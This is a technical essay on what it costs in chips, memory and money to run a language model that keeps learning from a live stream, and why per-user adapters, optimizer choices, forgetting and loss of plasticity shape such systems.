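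6 × 32 billion × 50 = 9.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second

The NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 100 times as much. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, 80 GB of memory and a memory speed of 3.35 TB per second. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the same memory figures but twice the arithmetic speed, 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP per second. An asterisk marks this larger figure as the speed for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips weights set to zero. NVIDIA (2024) says in a footnote to an earlier datasheet that the speed halves without sparsity.

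| | Frozen, 1 byte per weight | Learning, 16 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (FLOP per second) | 3.2 × 10¹² | 9.6 × 10¹² |
| Share of one H100's peak | 0.3% | 1% |
| Memory | 1.04 TB | 16.64 TB |
| H100s needed to hold it | 13 | 208 |

The arithmetic would use about 1 per cent of one chip's computing power, but the operator needs 208 chips to hold the numbers in memory. Together, those chips would use about 0.005 per cent of their computing power. The 13 chips that hold the frozen model would also be nearly idle, but their operator can use the spare capacity to serve other people's requests.

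Both chip counts leave no room for activations or a KV cache, so a real system would need somewhat more. Actual training runs suggest that 208 is about right. *Kimi K2.5* reports training that model on multiples of 32 machines, which is at least 256 chips at eight per machine. *Dion3* (2026) also says that the developers spread one copy of Kimi K2 over a group of 256 chips. The comparison is rough, because *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training with MuonClip, an optimizer whose main part keeps one running average per weight where Adam keeps two, but those runs also needed a lot of memory for activations.

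Newer chips have more memory, so an operator would need fewer of them. AMD loads the weights of a frozen Kimi K3, about 1.56 TB, onto eight of its MI355X chips. But newer chips help the frozen model just as much, and the learner still needs sixteen times as much memory as the frozen model.

### Why the learner works in chunks

On 208 H100s, the example learner could not update all its weights after every token. For each update, the chips have to read the weights, gradients and optimizer state and write new values back. An H100 holding 80 GB of data takes about 24 milliseconds to read it all and about the same time to write it. The chips work in parallel, so the whole update takes about 48 milliseconds plus communication time, but at 50 tokens a second, a new token arrives every 20 milliseconds.

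Doubling the number of chips, leaving each half full, would cut the time to 24 milliseconds, which is still too slow. Using longer chunks solves the problem much more cheaply.

| Chunk (tokens) | Time between updates | Share spent reading and writing state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 239% |
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 24% |
| 128 | 2.6 seconds | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 0.24% |
| 50,000 | 17 minutes | 0.005% |

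A mixture-of-experts model could also reduce the cost of a learning step. A single token passes through only a few experts, so the gradient is zero for most of the weights and the chips could skip updating them. Standard Adam still updates every weight, because its running averages keep decaying and moving the weights even when the new gradient is zero, but a modified optimizer could avoid this. The saving disappears as chunks grow. Over 1,000 tokens, each expert handles about 21 on average, so most experts need an update.

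Larger chunks delay updates to the model's weights. With chunks of 1,000 tokens, a correction at the start of a chunk can't affect the weights for 20 seconds. This probably matters little, since the model can still use the correction from its context window. A delay of 17 minutes is more serious if the model is repeating a mistake that the context alone doesn't fix.

The learner also takes fewer steps, and it can't make up for that just by taking bigger ones. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights at batch sizes from one text sequence to 4,096. The best learning rate for Adam rose only about threefold when they went from one sequence per update to 1,024.

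Very long chunks use the hardware more efficiently. Above about 50,000 tokens, or 250 per chip, the example learner's chips would spend more time on arithmetic than on moving state. This fits the advice of Marek and colleagues that a chip needs at least several hundred tokens per update to work efficiently. But this efficiency matters little to an operator with one stream, whose chips would be idle nearly all the time anyway.

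After each update, the KV cache still holds keys and values computed with the old weights. The operator can keep them and accept the mismatch, or recompute them. For a context of 100,000 tokens, recomputing takes at least 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 33 times as much as learning from a 1,000-token chunk. Doing this every 20 seconds would use about a third of one H100's peak throughput, whereas learning alone uses close to 1 per cent. The 208 chips could easily handle the extra work.

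### Keeping pace with the stream

A learner has to finish one update before the next chunk is ready, or it falls behind. Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, express this as a comparison between the arithmetic available and the arithmetic required:

F_avail = P·b/r

ρ = F_req/F_avail

Here P is the FLOP per second available for training, b is the number of examples in a chunk, and r is the number of examples that arrive each second, so a new chunk is complete every b/r seconds. F_req is the number of FLOP the method needs for each chunk. The method keeps pace if ρ is 1 or less.

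With 1,000-token chunks and the arithmetic of a single H100, the example learner has 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP available per chunk and needs 1.9 × 10¹⁴ for the two passes, so ρ is about 0.01. ρ is the same for one-token chunks, because the available and required arithmetic shrink together, but the memory figures show that the learner can't keep up at that chunk size. For very large models, comparing times is safer. An update that takes 48 milliseconds and has to run every 20 milliseconds gives a ratio of 2.4.

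When ρ is above 1, the operator could put the waiting chunks in a queue, but the queue would grow until it filled the memory. The learner has to skip some of them instead, on average

S = max(0, ρ − 1)

for every chunk it learns from. At ρ = 3, it learns from one chunk in three. It still makes predictions for the others, using weights that are increasingly out of date.

Researchers used to ignore this problem by letting every method finish training before showing it more data. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) objected in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* that no real stream would pause. Their example was Twitter, where users posted 350,000 tweets a minute. A method that needed ten minutes to learn from one minute of tweets would have about 3.1 million more waiting when it finished.

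The researchers tested image models on 39 million dated photographs. The models predicted which of 712 places each photograph came from, then trained on the correct answer. The baseline was simple replay, which trained on 128 new photographs and 128 stored ones at each step. The researchers set the stream to exactly the speed this baseline could handle, so methods that needed more compute had to skip data.

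| Method | Arithmetic relative to simple replay | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 1 | 20.3 |
| ACE | 1 | 19.4 |
| LwF | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 16.1 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 13.6 |
| GSS | 6 | 9.1 |

An operator with enough hardware wouldn't need to skip any data, so Ghunaim and colleagues slowed the stream until each method could use all of it. They gave simple replay extra training steps so that it used as much compute as the more demanding method it was compared with. Simple replay beat GSS by 17 percentage points and PoLRS by 9.5. Methods for a live learner should therefore be compared at equal compute, since several simple updates may help more than one complex update.

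DuoCL is an attempt to learn something from every chunk and still pay for some backward passes. It divides an image classifier into a backbone, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer that turns features into a label. The fast path updates the final layer without any gradient. It keeps running totals that relate the features F to the correct labels Y:

G ← G + FᵀF

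C ← C + FᵀY

It can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to calculate the best final layer directly from these totals as W = (G + λI)⁻¹C, where λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable and I is the identity matrix. The classifier has already computed the features to make its prediction, so adding them to the totals takes very little compute, and the system solves for W only occasionally.

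The slow path trains the backbone by ordinary gradient descent. The system collects a random sample of examples over a window of K chunks and trains on it during the following window. To keep within the budget, it limits the number of examples m so that

(s·m/b)·F_slow ≤ K·F_avail

where s is the number of gradient steps and F_slow the cost of one such step on a chunk. When the backbone changes, its features change as well, and the old totals no longer fit. DuoCL runs the retained examples through the old and new backbones, estimates a matrix that converts old features into new ones, and applies it to the totals.

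Arockiaraj and colleagues compared the system with eight others at training budgets equal to one, two and three forward passes per chunk. At the lowest budget, simple replay had a ρ of 6 and skipped five chunks for each one it learned from. This matches the 6-FLOP rule, because training on a new chunk and an equal amount of stored data takes as much compute as six forward passes. DuoCL's fast path had a ρ of 0.01.

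On CLEAR-100, which contains photographs of subjects whose appearance changes over the years, DuoCL reached 83.9 per cent at the lowest budget, against 62.7 per cent for the best alternative. With three times the budget, the alternative rose to 76.6 per cent, while DuoCL hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, DuoCL led by less than half a point at the highest budget. Its average lead over all data sets and budgets was 9.67 points.

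Most of this success seems to come from the fast path. In one test on CIFAR-100, the fast path alone reached 81.7 per cent accuracy, and adding the slow path raised this to 86.6. In one of eight other comparisons, the fast path did better without the slow path. The backbones had already learned good features from a large set of labelled pictures. A language model learning a new skill may need to change its inner layers much more, and DuoCL's results on image classification don't show how often that would require a backward pass.

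### Making the step cheaper

The easiest way to save memory is to use a simpler optimizer. According to *SignMuon* (2026), an Adam-type method stores 8 bytes of running averages per weight, SignMuon stores 4, and the simplest method in its comparison stores none. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic update rule, also stores none. Adafactor, a variant of Adam, stores almost none because it keeps only one total for each row and column of a weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that is 2,000 numbers instead of the 2 million Adam would need.

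Developers have mostly avoided SGD for language models because it seemed to learn far more slowly than Adam. Marek and colleagues trace the problem to large batches. They argue that big steps require an optimizer to predict the shape of the loss far from the current weights, which is hard without running averages, and that small steps require less prediction. In their tests on the 30-million-weight model, all four optimizers did best, and about equally well, at the smallest batch size.

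Adam itself needs an adjustment when batches are small. If β₂ is 0.95, the influence of a gradient halves after about 14 updates. That covers thousands of sequences when each update averages 512 of them, but only 14 when each update uses one, so the running average becomes very noisy. The researchers keep the half-life constant in tokens by changing β₂ with the batch size B:

β₂* = β₂^(B*/B)

When the batch shrinks from 512 sequences to one, the correction raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. With this change, small batches that had looked worse in an earlier study performed as well as large ones.

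They then trained a model with 1.3 billion weights. SGD with one sequence per update matched the baseline, which was Adam with 512 sequences per update. Adam and Adafactor with one sequence per update did better than the baseline. The comparison slightly favours SGD, because they tried four learning rates for it but used published default settings for the baseline. When they tuned the learning rate for every method on a model with 124 million weights, SGD did slightly worse.

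The experiments show that small batches are no obstacle in themselves, which is encouraging for continuous learning because it has to use them. However, the sequences came from a standard training collection, not from one person's working day. Successive chunks of a real stream are often about the same thing, so their errors don't average out as those of unrelated texts do. It is therefore still unclear whether SGD would remain stable on such a stream.

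Simple optimizers also make it easier to do without the 32-bit copy of the weights. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights, using Adafactor and 16-bit weights. They rounded each update up or down at random, with the odds set so that small changes survive on average. An operator can also update each layer as soon as the backward pass reaches it and then discard its gradient, so memory never has to hold all the gradients at once. Marek and colleagues found that small batches and Adafactor gave the performance of full fine-tuning with about as much memory as an adapter. They left open whether such training could use 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

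Applied to the example learner, these savings look like this:

| Method | Bytes per weight | Memory (TB) | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, mixed precision | 16 | 16.6 | 208 |
| One running average per weight | 12 | 12.5 | 156 |
| SGD with a 32-bit copy | 8 | 8.3 | 104 |
| Adafactor, 16-bit weights, gradients discarded at once | about 2 | 2.1 | 26 |
| Frozen, 8-bit weights | 1 | 1.0 | 13 |

If the Adafactor recipe worked at this scale, learning would need only twice the memory of the frozen model. That would lower the cost more than any likely saving in arithmetic. But this is a large extrapolation from a 4-billion-weight model fine-tuned on mathematics problems to a trillion-weight model learning from a stream for months. Each chip's memory would still be full, so each update would take about as long as before, and the learner would still need to process the stream in chunks.

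Muon and its relatives offer a smaller memory saving and have already worked at the trillion-weight scale. They store one running average for most weights but apply a series of matrix multiplications to it before each update. *Dion3* estimates that this takes 2 per cent of Kimi K2's training time, with 67 million tokens per update on 2,048 H100s. That is at least an eighth of a second per update. A smaller chunk of input doesn't reduce this work, and on 208 chips it might take more than a second. That would be practical for a learner that updated every 20 seconds, but probably not for one that updated every second.

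Operators can also move the optimizer state from the AI chips to a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version in which the server's main processor keeps the 32-bit numbers, runs the Adam update and sends new 16-bit weights back to the chips. The AI company Applied Compute stores optimizer state this way when it trains Kimi K3, and reduces both running averages to 16 bits. By also streaming data in and out of memory in pieces, it cut the number of chips needed for each copy of the model by about 40 per cent.

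This suits a slow stream especially well. If 26 H100s held the example learner's 16-bit weights, each chip would send 80 GB of gradients and receive 80 GB of new weights at every update. NVIDIA lists the H100's connection to the server at 128 GB per second, so the transfer would take 1.25 seconds. The main processor would probably need several more seconds to update 12 TB of state in its slower memory. This might just be fast enough for an update every 20 seconds.

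More radical methods avoid the backward pass. DuoCL's fast path avoids it for the last layer of a classifier. Doc-to-LoRA avoids it for language models by using a second network to generate an adapter from a document in a single forward pass. The main model stays frozen, and there are no gradients or optimizer state to store for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) tested how well a small Gemma model could answer questions from such adapters. The model scored 0.755 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, against 0.882 when the document was in its context window. On questions it got right with the text but wrong with the adapter, 46 per cent of its wrong answers matched the answer to a different question about the same passage. The information had apparently reached the weights, but the model often retrieved the wrong piece.

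Adding together adapters for several documents made the errors much worse, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to accumulate knowledge. Compiling a user's whole memory into one adapter worked better. When the model could also read relevant past conversations, its accuracy on a test of personal preferences was 39.1 per cent with the adapter and 39.0 per cent with the same memory as text. But the adapter saved only a modest number of tokens, and the network that generates the adapters needed ordinary training with backward passes.

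## Why private weights are expensive to serve

An operator needs at least 13 H100s to run the example model with frozen weights, whether it has one user or several thousand. Companies can sell the output of such models cheaply because thousands of people use the same chips at once, but people can share chips this way only if they all use the same weights. A model that learns separately from each user ends up with private weights, which belong to one user, organisation or agent, and most of the saving disappears.

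### One reading for many users

To generate a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits, which takes far longer than doing the arithmetic for one user. Serving software therefore groups requests from many users into a batch. The chip then reads each weight once, uses it for the whole batch, and generates one new token for each user.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the simplest case, a model that uses all its weights for every token, on one chip and with short conversations:

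time per pass = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

chip time per token = max(pN/bB, 2N/C)

N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory speed in bytes per second, C the arithmetic speed in FLOP per second and b the number of requests in the batch. In each formula the first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the slower one determines the total time.

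As long as reading is slower, adding a user costs almost nothing. The two times are equal at

b* = pC/2B

For an H100 with 16-bit weights, b* is about 295. Doubling the batch halves the cost per token until the batch reaches that size, after which adding requests only makes each one take longer.

A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch. Each token uses only a few of the weights, but the chips have to read all of them for a large batch, as Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. The break-even batch is therefore about 300 times the ratio of total to active weights. Pope takes this ratio as 8 for DeepSeek's model and gets 2,000 to 3,000 requests, but the weight counts he gives for the same model, 37 billion active out of 700 billion, would give about 5,700. He also says the figure of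 300 has stayed fairly stable over several generations of chips, so newer hardware doesn't remove the need for large batches.

At 8 bits per weight, the example model takes up 13 H100s, which need 24 milliseconds to read all its weights. At $2 per chip per hour, one pass through the weights costs about 0.017 cents in total, however many people share it.

| Users per pass | Share of arithmetic speed in use | Cost per million tokens |
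|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | $172 |
| 10 | 0.2% | $17 |
| 100 | 2% | $1.72 |
| 1,000 | 21% | $0.17 |
| 4,800 | 100% | $0.04 |

The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and ignores KV caches, which would need extra chips. Pope says the economics can be "a thousand times worse" without batching, and for this model they are nearly 5,000 times worse.

A lone user could narrow the gap by generating tokens faster. Each token uses only 32 billion weights, which the 13 chips could read in 0.7 milliseconds. At that speed a million tokens would cost about $5, which is still almost 150 times the price with a full batch. Few people can use 1,300 tokens a second, and real hardware would be slower because the chips have to exchange results several times in each layer. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, identifies the fixed delay in these exchanges as a critical bottleneck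 for fast inference.

Batching adds little delay. Pope compares it to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not, so a request that has just missed one gets its token within 40 milliseconds. Filling a large batch takes a lot of traffic, though. A batch of 2,000 at that pace produces about 128,000 tokens a second, which he estimates is a thousandth of Gemini's worldwide total. A medium-sized company could have enough traffic if all its customers used one model.

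### When every user has different weights

If each of the 4,800 users in the last row of the table had a private version of the whole model, the chips could not reuse the weights they read for one user to serve the next. The operator would have to store 4,800 copies, which would take 62,400 chips instead of 13, before adding any memory for learning. Each group of 13 chips would serve one user at 50 tokens a second, using about 0.025 per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

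When the chips aren't computing, they are either waiting for memory or idle, depending on the design, and the operator pays the same rent either way. If every token used all the weights, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. In a mixture-of-experts model with one slow user, they have little to read and mostly sit idle with their memory full.

Operators already store private data for each user in the form of a KV cache for every conversation. Pope estimates the size of Gemini's cache from Gemini's prices, which rise by half for contexts above 200,000 tokens. If that is the point where reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic, and if the model has 100 billion active weights, each token takes up just under 2 kilobytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs about 0.2 GB. Pope thinks the estimate may be a little low, and some other designs store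 far more per token, but a private copy of the example model is still much larger, at 1,040 GB.

Private weights still allow sharing between tokens in the same input. When a model reads a document, it processes many tokens in a single pass and loads the weights from memory once for all of them. This is why companies charge less for input than for output. Pope remembers output costing three to five times as much, which he takes as a sign that memory speed limits generation. A private learner can therefore process a 1,000-token chunk fairly efficiently, since the whole chunk shares its forward and backward passes, but it is inefficient when it writes an answer one token at a time.

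Speculative decoding helps a little. A method that needs less compute guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI reports that this can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost, but the gain from batching is a factor of thousands.

### The yearly bill

With the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, the example learner fills 208 H100s. If an operator rents them all year at $2 an hour, the bill is

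208 × $2 × 8,760 hours = $3.64 million

for a single user, which is more than almost any employer pays for one person's work.

If the model stays frozen and the user owns only an adapter with 1 per cent as many weights, the adapter's 10.4 billion weights need 166 GB at 16 bytes each, slightly more than two H100s can hold. Three chips cost $52,560 a year. If other users' adapters filled the spare room on the third, the cost would fall to $36,400. The user also pays for a share of the frozen model, whose 13 chips cost $228,000 a year, or $228 per user if 1,000 users share it.

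Both Erdil and Pope assume $2 an hour, but by late 2026 this is too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The price rose because demand for inference absorbed the spare capacity, and higher memory prices made new servers more expensive, which led some operators to delay or abandon new installations. Most people in the market had expected H100s to get cheaper as newer chips arrived.

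Prices have kept rising since. An index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

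| Price basis | Per H100-hour | All weights private, per year | 1% adapter on three chips, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's and Pope's assumption | $2.00 | $3.6 million | $53,000 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $4.3 million | $62,000 |
| Rental index, October 2026 | $2.74 | $5.0 million | $72,000 |
| Median advertised, October 2026 | $3.53 | $6.4 million | $93,000 |
| Nebius on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $8.2 million | $118,000 |

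Someone planning to keep a learner running all year would sign a contract, so the second and third rows are the most realistic.

These calculations assume that the learner stays in the chips' own memory all the time, which few users would need. Pope's account of how operators choose where to keep idle KV caches also applies to idle learners. Keeping data in fast memory is expensive but avoids having to reload it, while slower memory is cheaper but takes up chip time when the data is moved back. His rule of thumb is to choose a kind of memory that takes about as long to read in full as the data will sit unused. A full read takes about 20 milliseconds for a chip's own memory, 1 to 10 seconds for a server's ordinary memory, a minute for flash storage and an hour for spinning disks.

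A learner that worked 2,000 hours a year and was stored on flash or disk the rest of the time would need its 208 chips less than a quarter of the time. At $2 an hour per chip, that would reduce the bill to about $832,000, or $12,000 for the adapter on three chips, plus storage. The saving depends on someone else using the chips at night, but users in the same country tend to want them during the same office hours. It also shrinks if the learner has to follow a stream that never stops. The cheaper memory has also become much more expensive. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, were heading for about five times their level of a year earlier.

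The leaner training methods would save more. If the recipe with Adafactor and 16-bit weights worked at this scale, a fully private learner would fit on 26 chips and cost $456,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. That is an eighth of the original figure but still 2,000 times a user's $228 share of the frozen model. All these figures would be higher if they included KV caches, spare chips for breakdowns and the operator's profit.

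### Changing a hundredth of the weights

Because of these costs, the first products sold as continual learning will probably change about 1% of the weights or less. Many proposed methods never change the whole model, and most of the others could probably work almost as well by changing only an adapter. If the private weights are few enough, the operator can treat them much like a KV cache, as extra data sent with each request to a large model that everyone shares. Companies therefore have a strong reason to try adapters first, even if changing all the weights would work somewhat better.

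Private weights cost less per agent when many agents work on one problem for one customer. All the requests in a batch can then use the same private weights, and the operator can keep updating the whole model for all the agents together. With 1,000 agents, the $3.64 million comes to $3,640 per agent. If each agent processed 50 tokens a second and the model learned from all of them, the 208 chips would run at about 5 per cent of their arithmetic speed, though the agents' KV caches would need extra chips.

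Such a product is unlikely to come first, because few customers have a single problem worth millions of dollars a year, and the arrangement only makes sense if the learning method has to change all the weights. But it may not stay rare. SemiAnalysis already names work that runs many agents at once as the most visible source of new demand for chips in early 2026.

Even a 1 per cent adapter is expensive to serve. For the example model, it takes up 20.8 GB in 16-bit form, excluding any training data. The adapters of 1,000 users would fill 260 H100s, compared with 13 for the model they share. Each user would pay about $4,800 a year, 21 times the price of the frozen model alone. Batching still works, but the adapters account for most of the cost. With a 0.1 per cent adapter, each user would pay about $680 a year in total.

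### Serving many adapters over one model

A LoRA adapter leaves the original weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the narrow matrices, and α is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8 per cent as many.

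An operator could add the product to W and store the result, but that would create a private copy of the whole matrix. Multi-user servers keep the two parts separate. For user i, with input xᵢ and adapter matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ, the server computes

yᵢ = Wxᵢ + (α/r)Bᵢ(Aᵢxᵢ)

The server multiplies W by every user's input in one operation, so it reads W only once for the whole batch. It then computes the small second term separately for each user and adds it to the result.

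*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, credits this kind of serving to Punica, a 2023 system. S-LoRA, another system from that year, kept its adapters in the server's main memory and copied to the GPU only those that current requests needed. By 2025, this kind of serving was a standard feature of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs.

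In principle, an operator could also batch learning steps for many users, because the backward pass also multiplies by the shared W. With W frozen, each step takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full training. Thinking Machines notes that an adapter can be trained on only slightly more chips than are needed to serve the model.

More recently, *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) gave one system several adapters, kept on disk and loaded one at a time. For each chunk of input, the frozen model produces a list of numbers that summarises the text, and the system compares this summary with one stored for each adapter. If the nearest is close enough, the system loads that adapter and trains it further. Otherwise, it creates a new adapter or, when the pool is full, overwrites the least used one. Choosing an adapter adds about 0.5 per cent to the arithmetic of training, and the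 chip memory needed does not grow with the pool.

In CaLLM's online mode, the system answers each chunk before learning from it and goes through the stream once, much as the strict definition requires. In this mode, a moderate-sized pool of adapters did better than either a single adapter or a separate one for every task. Celik and colleagues think that mixing similar tasks in one adapter has an effect like replay. If the same is true of similar users, giving each user a fully private adapter could make learning worse as well as more expensive. However, the experiment shuffled chunks from different tasks together, while a person at work tends to stay on one subject for hours. Loading one adapter at a time also suits a single learner better than a busy server, which needs to combine many adapters in one batch.

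### What an adapter has room to learn

Small adapters are useful only if they can learn what a job requires. Thinking Machines tested this by training Llama and Qwen models on instruction and reasoning datasets, comparing adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, each at its best learning rate. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. When a dataset was too large for an adapter, the model kept learning but more slowly, and lower-rank adapters reached this point sooner.

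An adapter's performance depends on which layers it covers. Many developers followed the original LoRA paper and attached adapters only to the attention layers. In an eight-billion-weight model, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion weights performed worse than one with 0.24 billion weights in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's weights. Large training batches also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, but a live learner would rarely have this problem because it updates after short chunks.

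In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains this by how little information the training provides. The usual algorithms give each attempt at a problem a single score, which carries about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore yields at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-weight model has 3 million weights to store them in.

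When an agent learns a job, the skills that notes fail to capture probably have to come from rewards. An agent that finished 100 tasks a day and received one score for each would gather 36,500 bits in a year, which even a tiny adapter could store. But the agent would learn slowly, needing about 145 years to make the 5.3 million attempts on which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Thinking Machines notes that other algorithms might extract much more from each attempt, for instance by learning to predict what happens next.

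Text contains more information. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that a typical text contains about 1 bit per token, which is an upper limit on the storage needed to memorise it. On those figures, a 1 per cent adapter for the example model could hold 20.8 billion tokens. A stream of 50 tokens a second, or 1.6 billion a year, would fill it in 13 years, and would take more than a year to fill an adapter a tenth of the size. These figures are optimistic because the 2-bit result came from long training on artificial data, and a learner that sees everything once will store much less.

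mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* later repeated the experiments on a Qwen model with four billion weights and got broadly the same result, that adapters can match full fine-tuning when there is little data. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the independent researcher kalomaze also concludes from the original work that an adapter is limited mainly by how much information the training signal carries.

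Adapters do fall behind full fine-tuning when the training resembles pre-training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of further pre-training. Adapters of the usual low ranks learned less of the new subject but did less damage to the model's other abilities. An adapter is therefore a reasonable way to teach a model one firm's procedures, but a doubtful way to teach it a whole new field.

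LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Celik and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA training on a few tasks in sequence badly damaged a model's general abilities and its ability to follow instructions. An operator can restore the original model by switching the adapter off, but the user then loses everything the adapter had learned. The Thinking Machines experiments didn't test sequential training, because each trained an adapter on one collection and stopped. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2025) proposed rank-1 adapters in *Write small, learn forever* as a way to keep a model learning while it runs. They work at Baseten, which sells inference and would benefit if the idea succeeded, but they open with the caveat that they no longer know whether LoRA is the right way to think about continual learning.

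## What is lost and gained against batch training

An operator who gives each user an adapter still has to train it on whatever that user produces. This is poor training material because it arrives in one stream, in one order, and only as fast as events happen, whereas a laboratory chooses its data, shuffles them and can repeat the best parts several times. A network trained on a live stream tends to lose old abilities, and after long training it may also get worse at learning anything new.

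### What batch training buys

A laboratory that collects its data before training can remove duplicates, spam and errors, and repeat the passages a model learns most from. A live learner can filter its stream too, but it has to decide immediately, without knowing which topics will matter later.

Shuffling probably matters more than filtering, because it lets the peculiarities of single passages cancel out within each update. Neighbouring chunks of a stream resemble each other, so their gradients do too. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of successive updates and found them strongly correlated on a continuous video but uncorrelated on shuffled clips. A hundred consecutive updates can therefore move the weights a long way based on a single scene.

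With a stored dataset, thousands of chips can also train in parallel. Kimi K2's training used about 67 million tokens per update, and a stream of 50 tokens a second takes more than 15 days to supply that many. More chips wouldn't shorten the wait, because they can't process tokens that haven't arrived.

### How a network forgets

Suppose a model that writes good French and good Python spends a month with a Python programmer. Each learning step lowers the loss on the current chunk of code, and nothing in the calculation measures the effect on French. But the two abilities share many of the same weights. To a first approximation, a step on new material changes the loss on old material by

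ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where g_new is the gradient on the new material, g_old is the gradient the old material would produce, and η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the French improves as well. If they point in opposite directions, it gets worse, and no French arrives to reverse the damage. In shuffled training, French turns up again within a few updates and pulls the weights back. Catastrophic forgetting is what happens when this correction is missing.

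### How a network stops learning

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting. A network that has lost plasticity may still remember its old tasks, but it learns a new one more slowly or less well than a newly initialized network would.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. They paired the classes to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each pair, a network made 250 passes over 1,200 small training images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a network that kept its ability to learn would have kept its score. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did only about as well as a linear network, which has no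 hidden layers.

A test on handwritten digits came closer to a live stream. The network saw 60,000 images one at a time, once each, and then had to learn them again with the pixels rearranged. Over 800 rearrangements, its accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. Performance can also collapse when the task stays the same. A simulated four-legged robot, trained with the widely used algorithm PPO on an unchanging floor, improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

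Inside the failing networks, many units had gone dormant, producing almost no output for nearly any input. The slope for a weight is the output of the unit that feeds it multiplied by an error signal, so the weights leading out of a dormant unit have slopes near zero and learn very little. The units that stayed active became more alike, which left the network with fewer distinct features to build on. Weights also tended to grow, and a step of a given size makes less difference to a large weight than to a small one. Standard tools such as Adam, dropout and normalization made the loss of plasticity worse. L2 regularization, which pulls every weight gently towards zero, reduced it in many cases.

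Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new ones. After each ordinary learning step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score u for each unit, with u ← 0.99u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|, where h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is quiet or if the next layer hardly uses it.
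2. It sets aside units below a minimum age, which was 100 updates in the ImageNet test, so that new units have time to become useful.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units to a running count. When the count passes one, it selects the unit with the lowest score.
4. It gives that unit fresh random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its score and age.

The new unit doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes the zeros. Replacement is rare; in one experiment, the method replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. It kept networks learning over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It needs very little memory because it stores a score and an age for each unit, whereas Adam stores two numbers for each weight. In reinforcement learning, it also needed a little L2 regularization because its results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

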